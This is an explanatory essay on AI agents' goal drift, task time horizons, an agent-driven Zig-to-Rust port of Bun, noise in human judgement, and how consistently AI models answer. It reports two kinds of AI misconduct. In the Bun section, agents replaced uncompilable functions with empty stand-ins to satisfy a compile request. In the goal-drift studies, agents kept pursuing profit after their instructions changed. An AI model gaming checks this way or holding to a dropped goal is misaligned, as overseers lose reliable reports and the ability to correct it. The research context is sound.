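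All four models drifted from their goals. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Drift fell significantly in every case when the instructions also told the agent that this was its only goal and to ignore the other. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

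Since a few extra words made so much difference, some of the drift may have come from doubt about what the employer wanted. A human fund manager who kept getting angry letters from a pension board might also conclude that her mandate had changed. But Arike and colleagues also found that drift was associated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns in the context as it got longer. That is closer to what Sinha and colleagues saw in running totals.

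*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model continue a record in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. The instructions still stated the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from it. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered reliably, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions said explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

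In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, then ten more when it should have returned to the main one. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. The others put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones the fund already owned. Thinking protected models against arithmetic errors in a record, but it helped only partly here, perhaps because the new model inherits the drifting manager's portfolio as well as its bad example. An insurer would run this risk at each handover if it had a cheap agent open every file and pass the difficult ones to a better agent.

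The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room. The agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients pushed them to go by medical need instead. When the models took over from a record in which an agent had drifted under this pressure, all but Qwen3-235B largely returned to the assigned goal. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a fund. Few people would admire an agent for sticking to this goal, and the researchers warn that agents that resist drift may also be harder to correct.

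They also found a case in which agents were too persistent. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote the instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Evidently, an agent that has worked steadily toward a goal for a long time can keep pursuing it after its employer has dropped it.

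### How long a task agents can complete

Some results look much better for agents. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 4.9 hours at a 50 percent success rate. Opus 4.6, released three months later, had a horizon of about 12 hours at the same rate. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023.

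A 12-hour horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people. Still, the longer tasks require an agent to sustain a line of work. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

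METR also reports an 80 percent horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time, which is far shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, the 80 percent horizon would be 0.32 times the 50 percent one (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5). The reported ratios are lower. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had horizons of 27 and 289 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. On the current set, Metavert lists 49 minutes and 4.9 hours for the same model, a ratio of 0.17, and 70 minutes and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a ratio of 0.10.

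An employer who needs four jobs in five to succeed should give Opus 4.6 jobs that take about an hour rather than half a day. But the gap between the two horizons is not evidence that the model's error rate rises as it works. If it did, the model would do well on short tasks and then fail abruptly on longer ones, which would bring the 80 percent horizon closer to the 50 percent one and raise their ratio above 0.32.

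A low ratio also doesn't mean that agents become more careful as they go along, because the tasks differ in kind as well as length. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent makes a fatal error once in ten hours, on average, on half of its tasks, and once every half hour on the other half. Its error rate never changes during a task, yet its 80 and 50 percent horizons would be about 14 and 67 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Such a mixture could also hide a real loss of focus, because the mixture lowers the ratio while a loss of focus raises it. The ratio for Opus 4.5 also changed from one set of tasks to the other, which is another reason not to infer much about an agent's psychology from it.

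METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It added the warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers need enough tasks around a given length, including some that the model fails, to estimate a 50 percent horizon there. The uncertainty is already large for Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate has a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. An employer could infer from a reported horizon of several days that the model had exceeded what the test can reliably measure, but could not tell by how much.

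The tasks are also more neatly defined than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the results as a whole. This helps explain why agents with long horizons did poorly in MerchantBench. Claude Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, finished its simulated year with about a sixth of the novices' assets even with the better harness. Running a shop for a year requires noticing slow changes and revising old decisions, which self-contained programming tasks rarely require.

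### Eleven days on one program

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to the language Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days and cost around $165,000, and the new version passed all the existing tests, more than 57,000 on each operating system.

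Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and concluded that the new Bun was in everyday use.

No single instance had to keep the whole job in its context. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, programs that split the work among instances, up to 64 at a time. For each file, one instance wrote the translation, two others with separate contexts looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The instances followed written guides for translating each pattern. After that, they could see what remained to do from a list of compiler errors (places where the code breaks the rules of Rust) and later from a list of failing tests. These lists worked like the reminders in Serval's experiment, because they came from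 outside the model and were exact. The agents could also check their repairs against the lists.

The agents still went off course. About two minutes into the full translation, instances that shared a copy of the code began interfering with one another's unsaved changes, and Sumner had to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which met the request but defeated its purpose. He told the reviewing instances to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem disappeared within a few hours. For most of the 11 days, he read the output and changed the workflows when something went wrong, so he was partly responsible for keeping the agents on task.

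By METR's definition, part of the port was a large number of short tasks. The first translation of the 1,448 files took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and many instances could work on it in parallel. Making the pieces work together was a longer task by the same definition. Removing circular dependencies in the code exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, and fixing one fault could reveal another. Even so, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full test run on Bun's servers.

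An insurer could organise its claims department the same way, with separate instances to write and review each decision. But the old version of Bun already did what the new one had to do, and the tests could show within minutes or hours where the two differed. In a fraud inquiry, there is no known correct answer to check a decision against. There was none in MerchantBench either, where the shop's operator often learned that a product was bad only when customers returned it.

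## What inconsistent judgement costs people

A claims handler can stay on task all day and still offer two customers different sums for the same dent. She might have offered the first customer more on another morning, and a colleague might have offered both of them less. Psychologists call unwanted variation between judgements of the same case "noise". Bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always underpaying young drivers.

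### Bias and noise

Suppose the insurer later learns the right payment for every claim and can work out how far each of a handler's decisions was off. Her bias is the average of these errors. Her noise is their standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an error from the average. If the insurer squares each error and takes the mean, the result is

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

The formula holds because each error is the bias plus a deviation from it. Squaring that sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared and twice their product. The products cancel out over many cases because the deviations average zero.

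A handler who overpays by $10 on average, with noise of $20, has a mean squared error of 100 + 400 = 500. If she eliminates the noise but still overpays by $10, the error drops to 100, even though she knows no more about cars than before.

Whether this is the right way to count errors depends on what they cost. If the insurer cares only about its total bill, an overpayment of $20 and an underpayment of $20 cancel, and noise is harmless. Pricing errors don't cancel. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* gives the example of two quotes, $9,500 and $16,700, for the same risk. The low quote may win business that loses money, and the high one may send the customer to a competitor. Squared error roughly approximates the harm in cases like this, where errors in both directions do damage and large ones do the most.

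Noise can come from differences between people or from changes within one person. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe two doctors in the same city who reach different diagnoses for identical patients, and one doctor who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. The squares of these two parts also add up to the square of the total, so $16 of noise between handlers and $12 within each handler would make $20 in total (256 + 144 = 400).

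Suppose the insurer picks one of these handlers at random, makes her perfectly consistent and gives her every file. This removes the $12 of variation in her own judgements, but her personal leaning now biases every claim instead of only her share. The expected error falls only from 500 to 356. To reach 100, the insurer would have to settle each claim at the average of what all its handlers would have paid. A digital mind that never varied, but was otherwise only as good as a typical handler, would also leave the expected error at 356.

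### Noise audits

An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same cases to several people, who work separately, and comparing their decisions. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Daniel Kahneman describes such an audit at an insurance company. The company constructed realistic, routine cases of financial firms seeking cover against fraud, and about 50 specialists priced each one. The measure of noise was the difference between two randomly chosen specialists' prices, divided by the average of those two prices. Quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by $7,200 and average $13,100, which gives 55 percent.

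According to *How noisy is your company* in strategy+business, the premiums set by an insurance company's underwriters differed by a median of 55 percent. Its claims adjusters differed by a median of 43 percent on identical claims. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgements, the median answer was 10 percent.

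If the adjusters' payments followed a bell curve, a median difference of 43 percent would mean noise of about 45 percent of the average payment, or $900 on a $2,000 claim. An insurer would soon notice an adjuster who overpaid every customer by $900, because her bias would show up in the accounts. Noise of the same size adds as much to the squared error but is hard to see in the totals, which may be why the executives guessed so low. An audit may overstate the noise in everyday work, where an underwriter can ask a colleague or look up a similar case.

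Criminal courts show differences of about the same size. In a study reported in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. These errors don't cancel out, because one defendant's short sentence doesn't help another who got a long one.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, analysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, each with a firm diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. The psychologists rated how psychotic each patient seemed, using only the patient's scores on a personality questionnaire. Accuracy is the correlation between ratings and diagnoses, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for a perfect match. The psychologists' accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.39, with a mean of 0.28.

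When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, accuracy rose to 0.35. Averaging helps only if people disagree, and a rise of this size implies that two clinicians' ratings of the same patients correlated at only about 0.6. The clinicians all had to spread their ratings over the scale in the same proportions, so they disagreed about which patients were psychotic, and none of the disagreement came from some clinicians being readier than others to call people psychotic.

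Changes within one person are harder to measure, because people remember earlier cases. The most famous evidence for such changes is disputed. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and that the rate recovered after a break for food. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases wasn't random, since prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last in a session. Favourable rulings also take longer, and Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that part of the drop would appear if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break. The judges may well have grown tired or hungry, but the study is poor evidence of how much that changed their decisions.

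### Separating consistency from knowledge

Noise audits don't reveal how much more accurate a person would be if she were consistent. Psychologists have a formula for that, based on the lens model of Egon Brunswik. It treats a judgement as a prediction from cues, which are facts such as the age of a car and the size of a dent. Researchers fit one weighted sum of the cues to the true outcomes and another to the person's judgements. In its simple form, the lens model equation is

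accuracy = G × Re × Rs

Accuracy is the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how well her rule matches the world. Re measures how well the best weighted sum of these cues predicts the outcomes. Rs measures how closely her judgements follow her own weighted sum, which researchers interpret as how consistently she applies her rule.

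If G is 0.9 and both Re and Rs are 0.8, accuracy is 0.58. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72. If judgements and outcomes follow bell curves, that improvement would raise her chance of correctly picking the costlier of two claims from about 70 percent to 76 percent.

The full equation adds another term, C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²). C is the correlation between the part of the outcomes and the part of the judgements that the weighted sums don't explain. It is positive if the handler makes good use of something the sum leaves out, such as a fact the researchers didn't record, or the knowledge that a driver's youth matters mainly when the car is powerful. A handler who applied a rule like the one about young drivers identically every time would still have an Rs below 1, so Rs somewhat understates how consistent people are.

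### Models that outperform the people they copy

The closest existing test of the claim about consistency replaces a person with a formula based on her own past judgements. Researchers fit a weighted sum to those judgements and use it to decide in her place. They don't use data on how any case turned out, so the formula contains no information she lacked. It just applies her weights the same way each time. Psychologists call this bootstrapping.

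Goldberg built a model of each of the 29 psychologists, and 86 percent of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they copied. When he built each model from a tenth of the patient profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72 percent of comparisons.

The gain was small, from an average of 0.28 to 0.31, and the full lens equation explains why. The typical psychologist had a G of 0.68, an Re of 0.46 and an Rs of 0.77, which multiply to 0.24. Perfect consistency raises that to 0.31, a gain of 0.07. But the models lost the roughly 0.05 that the psychologists got from knowledge a weighted sum can't express. Pooling the psychologists' opinions worked better than modelling them individually. A model of the pooled opinion did slightly worse than the pooled opinion, because averaging had already removed most of the noise.

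Later reviews found larger gains on average. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled almost 320,000 judgements from 259 tasks in 78 papers. (The published 2008 version covers 249 tasks.) People's accuracy averaged 0.55 and their models' 0.64. On the same assumption about bell curves, a person would correctly pick the higher of two cases 69 percent of the time and her model 72 percent. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies that let people learn from feedback. They found the models ahead in 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. Their estimate rises to 0.23 after corrections for measurement error and other distortions, but the same corrections raise the figure for medical tasks from 0.01 to 0.35, so the size of the gain depends heavily on them.

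Consistent copies of people's judgement improved on experts much less than on novices. Karelaia and Hogarth put the gain at 0.11 for novices and 0.01 for experts. Kaufmann and Wittmann put it at 0.12 and 0.03, with a margin of error for experts that includes zero. On this evidence, an insurer that replaced its experienced handlers with consistent copies of them could expect barely better judgements.

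Experts could still benefit from being more consistent, though. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which suggests that the experts made more use of knowledge outside the weighted sum. Models of the experts lost that knowledge, so their consistency had to make up for the loss before they could outperform the experts. A digital mind need not be a weighted sum. If it had everything the expert knew and applied it without variation, it would gain consistency without losing knowledge, but we can't tell from these studies how large the benefit would be.

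### Is consistency the reason?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave reasons not to credit the whole gain to consistency. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) notes that a model of a judge should be compared both with the judge and with weighted sums whose weights are not derived from her judgements. If those sums predict just as well, her particular weights contributed little. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had already argued that even sums with random weights were superior to real judges.

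One of his examples concerns admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. An equally weighted sum of test score, college grades and the selectivity of the college correlated 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. This comparison overstates the formula's advantage, since only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings. The committee had also rejected the applicants it liked least, which makes its judgement look worse among those who remained.

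Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which facts matter and in which direction they point, but bad at combining them. If so, formulas outperform people partly because they combine the facts properly, and a digital mind that combined facts as badly as a person does would lack that advantage even if it were perfectly consistent. But his results also fit the case for consistency, because formulas with equal or random weights also treat like cases alike, and it would be hard for them to outperform a judge who applied a good rule consistently.

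Whether a model predicts better than the person it imitates can also depend on how researchers prepare the cues. Dawes describes a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict, from five financial ratios, which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and the models of their judgement 72 percent, and most officers beat their own model. Goldberg then rescaled the ratios, several of which had very lopsided distributions, and rebuilt the models. After this change, 72 percent of the models beat their officers.

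### When a steady rule goes wrong

Applying a rule more consistently doesn't correct what is wrong with the rule. Dawes cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's table, models of those ratings did no better than the doctors (a difference of −0.01). But a formula fitted to the survival times did predict them, using the same features the doctors had recorded. The doctors had recorded useful information but combined it in the wrong way, so combining it that way more consistently couldn't help.

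The lens model also misses constant bias. If a handler added $500 to every payment, her payments would correlate with the right answers as well as before, and a model fitted to her decisions would also add the $500. The gains in these studies are therefore gains in putting cases in the right order.

A fixed rule also misses rare facts that should settle a case. For example, a photograph in the file might show that the car was already a wreck before the policy began. A person who sees it refuses the claim, but a formula based on the car's age and the size of the dent pays in full. Suppose the formula removes noise of $900, as in the insurance audit, but makes a $9,000 error each time it misses such a fact. Measured by squared error, the formula is better than the person only if these facts turn up in fewer than one file in a hundred. This calculation favours the person, because it assumes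 that she notices every decisive fact and never imagines one.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that reading the file for oneself does matter. Models beat people by 0.10 when researchers gave people the values of the cues, but by only 0.05 when people had to work out the cues themselves. Most office work is closer to the second situation, and so is the work of a digital mind that reads the whole file. Such a mind could notice the photograph as a person would, so this objection counts more against simple formulas than against the claim that a consistent mind of equal skill would do better.

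## How consistent AI systems are

An insurer that gives a language model the same claim twice will often get two differently worded decisions, and sometimes two different payout amounts. People tend to expect machines to give the same answer every time, as a calculator does. Harel and Marron (2023), in *The Human-or-Machine Matter*, list among everyday intuitions that a person repeating a task varies more than a machine does, but they offer no measurements.

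### Why the same question gets different answers

Much of the variation in a model's output is deliberate. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the pick favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely one.

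Setting the temperature to zero takes no extra computing time, but it can reduce quality. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that an agent may need a higher temperature to reach its best accuracy, and that variety is an advantage in brainstorming. Customers also can't change the temperature of thinking models.

Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, because computers round their sums. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s together first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. A model calculates its probabilities from an enormous number of such sums, so the order of addition changes them slightly.

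According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the order changes because a server processes many customers' requests together. The number of requests in a batch affects how the server divides each sum among the parts of a chip. An insurer's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the context for the next, so one small difference can lead to others.

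The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model, though the company had made little effort to optimise it.

No setting removes a model's sensitivity to wording. If a customer lists the damage in a different order, the model has a different context and computes different probabilities. The insurer could put every claim into a standard form first, but someone would have to interpret the customer's words to fill it in, and the form would leave out any details it had no box for.

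Answers also change when a developer replaces a model with a new version. A company can keep using the old version for as long as it likes if it holds the weights, but it will miss later improvements. If it rents the model over the internet, it can use the old version only while the developer offers it.

### What an insurer would want from consistency

Repeating an answer exactly helps an auditor reproduce a decision, but it does little for customers. Two people with the same dent send different files. One writes "rear bumper" and the other "back bumper", and one of the photographs is darker. Suppose a model sets the payout at $900 for the first file and $1,300 for the second. With the temperature at zero and the rounding fixed, it will produce the same two amounts every time the insurer runs the files, but the customers will still get different amounts for the same dent.

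Customers with equivalent claims need equivalent decisions, but the wording can differ. The first difference among the Feynman answers was harmless because Queens is part of New York City.

An employer also wants work of even quality. If a human claims handler has settled one awkward three-car crash, her manager can reasonably give her another. The manager has less reason to assume that a model that handled one case can handle a similar one. GPT-5, for example, succeeded every time at some of METR's tasks and failed every time at others that take people about as long, so its success at one task was a poor guide to whether it would succeed at another.

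### Two workers with the same average

An average success rate doesn't show whether a worker fails at random or always on the same cases. One way to tell is to measure pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass^k is p^k. For a set of tasks, researchers average pass^k across the tasks. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

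Suppose two workers each settle 90 percent of claims correctly, and each tries every claim eight times.

| Worker | One attempt succeeds | All eight succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every claim | 90% | 43% | Almost 100% |
| Always right on 90% of claims, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Rabanser and colleagues prefer the worker who always fails on the same claims, because recurring faults are easier to find. But when failures are random, a second attempt will usually correct a mistake that somebody has noticed. Which worker is better therefore depends on whether the insurer can more easily recognise a difficult type of claim or a wrong decision.

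Pass^k also mixes consistency with skill. A worker who gets every claim wrong has a pass^k of zero, though nobody could be more consistent.

### Agents that repeat the same task

Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency separately from skill by having 15 models attempt the same tasks five times each. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks included 165 from GAIA, a test for general assistants that have to search the web and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline's customers. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever they could.

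For each task they took the share of successful runs, p̂, and calculated

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes or five failures score 1. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard for the study, the 15 scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, each score can be converted into the chance that, of two runs of the same task, one succeeds and the other fails. That chance is about 8 percent for the most consistent agent and about 28 percent for the least consistent.

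Rabanser and colleagues call such consistency low. It is too low for an airline, which could refund one customer and refuse the next on identical facts. But the failures are far from random. The most accurate agent mostly failed at the same tasks each time. It succeeded in 80 percent of runs, and two of its runs at the same task ended differently about 9 percent of the time. If it had had an 80 percent chance of success on every task, they would have ended differently 32 percent of the time.

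Grouping the agents on the dashboard by accuracy gives a rough idea of whether consistency has kept up:

| Agents | Average accuracy | Average outcome consistency | Two runs end differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five least accurate | 33% | 0.71 | 18% |
| Five in the middle | 56% | 0.67 | 21% |
| Five most accurate | 77% | 0.81 | 12% |

The top group's failure rate was about two thirds lower than the bottom group's, at 23 percent compared with 67, but its rate of disagreement between runs was only about a third lower. The weakest agents look fairly consistent because they fail at many tasks every time. The least accurate agent succeeded in 17 percent of runs but scored 0.80 for consistency, higher than ten of the others.

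Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with how well an agent copes with changed conditions and how well it can tell when it has succeeded into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. It improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal (2026) studied ten models on long tasks and likewise argues for measuring reliability alongside capability.

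In the Princeton tests, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so don't always take the same one. All the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. The varying order matters little if the result is right, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

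The measurements have some weaknesses. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task accounts for nearly 4 percent of an agent's result. On GAIA, the agents searched the live web, so some of the variation may have come from the pages they found. The study's preprint reported consistency scores that were too low, because an error in its formula gave zero to every task where the five runs did not all agree. The figures above come from the corrected version.

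### Asking in other words

Rabanser and colleagues also tested sensitivity to wording. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite each task five times as if typed in a hurry, with abbreviations, typos and unfinished sentences, while keeping all the information. They divided each agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals, and capped the result at 1.

The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost roughly a quarter of its successes when the wording changed. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. This is probably because an airline agent has only a few possible actions, so a slightly different reading of a request usually leads to the same action. An agent that can search the whole web may take different steps and build on its first misunderstanding.

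Most agents coped better when the researchers made the agents' tools fail. Scores on that test ranged from 0.81 to 1. An agent can retry a search that returns an error message, but nothing alerts it when it misreads a question.

The wording test probably understates the problem, because it compares only totals. Suppose a model settles 80 of 100 claims correctly. When the claims are reworded, it again settles 80 correctly, but 15 of these are claims it got wrong the first time, replacing 15 it got right. It would get a perfect score for consistency, although 30 customers' results depended on how they wrote. To avoid this, researchers have to compare the answers claim by claim. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose statistical methods for doing so, both for an agent's final outputs and for the steps it takes.

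### Scattered errors and steady errors

A capable AI might become dangerous by consistently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or by behaving inconsistently, like a "hot mess", and failing in ways that serve no goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure is more common in current models.

They split each model's error into squared bias and variance, the same two parts that make up a claims handler's error, and defined

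error-incoherence = variance / total error

A model's error-incoherence is 0 if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and 1 if its errors scatter around the right answer with no bias.

The researchers usually took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. For the science and general knowledge questions, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the context from sample to sample, so the variance on those questions includes some sensitivity to context as well as random sampling.

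In all these settings, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the errors in the longer runs were considerably more incoherent.

Incoherence may cause long reasoning rather than result from it. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons at length about a question it normally answers briefly may already have become incoherent. Either explanation is a problem for employers who want consistent work on long jobs, because those jobs need the most steps.

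Among the Qwen3 models, which ranged up to 32 billion weights, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions. But on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They found a clearer rise when they trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

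Rising incoherence doesn't necessarily mean that a model varies more, because it is a share of the error and the total error may be shrinking. The Princeton agents show how this can happen. If a task succeeds with probability p, its failure rate divides into

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first part is squared bias and the second is variance. The dashboard's figures imply that the least accurate agent's failure rate of 83 percent consists of about 77 points of bias and 6 of variance. The most accurate agent's 20 percent consists of about 15 points of bias and 5 of variance. Its error-incoherence is roughly three times as high, 23 percent against 8, yet it varies slightly less.

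Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal steadily. Their results support this only in part. They chose tasks with well-defined right answers, and they believe the models' training had not aimed at the wrong thing on these tasks. Where training does aim at the wrong thing, they expect bias, or consistent error, to come to dominate as models improve. For example, if an insurer meant to keep payments fair but trained a model to keep them low, the model would consistently underpay, and a more capable model would do so more reliably.

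### Comparing models with people

Neither Rabanser and colleagues nor Hägele and colleagues had people attempt the tasks they gave to models, so their results can't show whether a model varies more or less than a person. Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the survey, like Harel and Marron's list, is evidence about people's impressions.

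The noise audits of insurers can't fill the gap, because they measured how far apart different people's prices or payments were, while the Princeton tests recorded whether one agent's runs succeeded or failed. Subtracting 9 percent of pairs of runs from 43 percent of a payment would be meaningless.

A fair comparison would ask people and a model to put a sum of money on the same insurance claims twice, with some claims reworded the second time. People would need weeks between rounds to forget their first decisions, whereas the model could start again immediately in a fresh context. Whatever the result, an insurer can already measure the variation in a model's decisions far more easily than in a claims handler's, because it can run one file through the model 30 times in an afternoon, with no information carried over between runs.

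### When voting helps

An operator who controls the software can lower the temperature and keep the rounding the same across runs, or run the model many times and take the most common answer. Defenders of the idea that machines are consistent can therefore argue that variation comes from the settings and is not a trait of the model. This is largely right when the same prompt is repeated exactly. It is much less convincing when a model responds differently to equivalent claims in different words, because the operator has no setting that prevents this.

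Averaging repeated runs reduces random variation. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in a science test, and averaged the probabilities it gave to the possible answers over groups of up to 32 runs. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and bias did not change. If a model set payments with a bias of $10 and a standard deviation of $20, averaging 16 runs would reduce the mean squared error from 500 to 125, but more runs could never bring it below 100.

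Voting on a decision, such as whether to pay a claim, has a stronger effect. It favours whichever answer the model gives more often:

| Chance that one run is right | Majority of 5 runs is right | Majority of 25 runs is right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

Voting would therefore correct most errors by the worker with a 90 percent chance of being right on every claim, but none by the worker that always fails on the same tenth of claims. It does harm on claims where the model is usually wrong. Of these customers, 40 percent would get the right decision from a single run, but only 15 percent would from a vote of 25 runs. The decisions would also look more uniform, so a reviewer comparing similar files would be less likely to spot the fault.

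This changes if there are many possible answers, as when the question asks for a date or a name. A right answer with 40 percent of the votes wins if the other 60 percent is scattered over a dozen wrong ones, but loses if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often.

The Princeton figures suggest a limit to how much voting could help a current agent. On a task that an agent gets right more often than not, its failure rate can't exceed the rate at which two of its runs disagree. Runs of the most accurate agent disagreed about 9 percent of the time, so a majority vote could raise its accuracy from 80 percent to at most 89 percent, unless its wrong answers varied enough for the correct answer to win with less than half the votes. The gain would probably be smaller, because voting would also lose some of the agent's occasional successes on tasks it usually fails.

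The two remedies also work against each other. If an operator removes all the randomness, 25 runs produce the same answer 25 times, so a vote is meaningless. For voting to help, the operator has to leave in some randomness or vary the input. For instance, an insurer could have the model judge five rewordings of each claim, which might also make the result less sensitive to wording but would cost about five times as much per claim.

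Hägele and colleagues point out that voting is impractical when an agent acts in the world, because the agent usually can't return to the starting point and try again. For example, a claims agent can draft five decisions from the same file and issue one, but it can't phone a witness five times and get an unrehearsed account each time.

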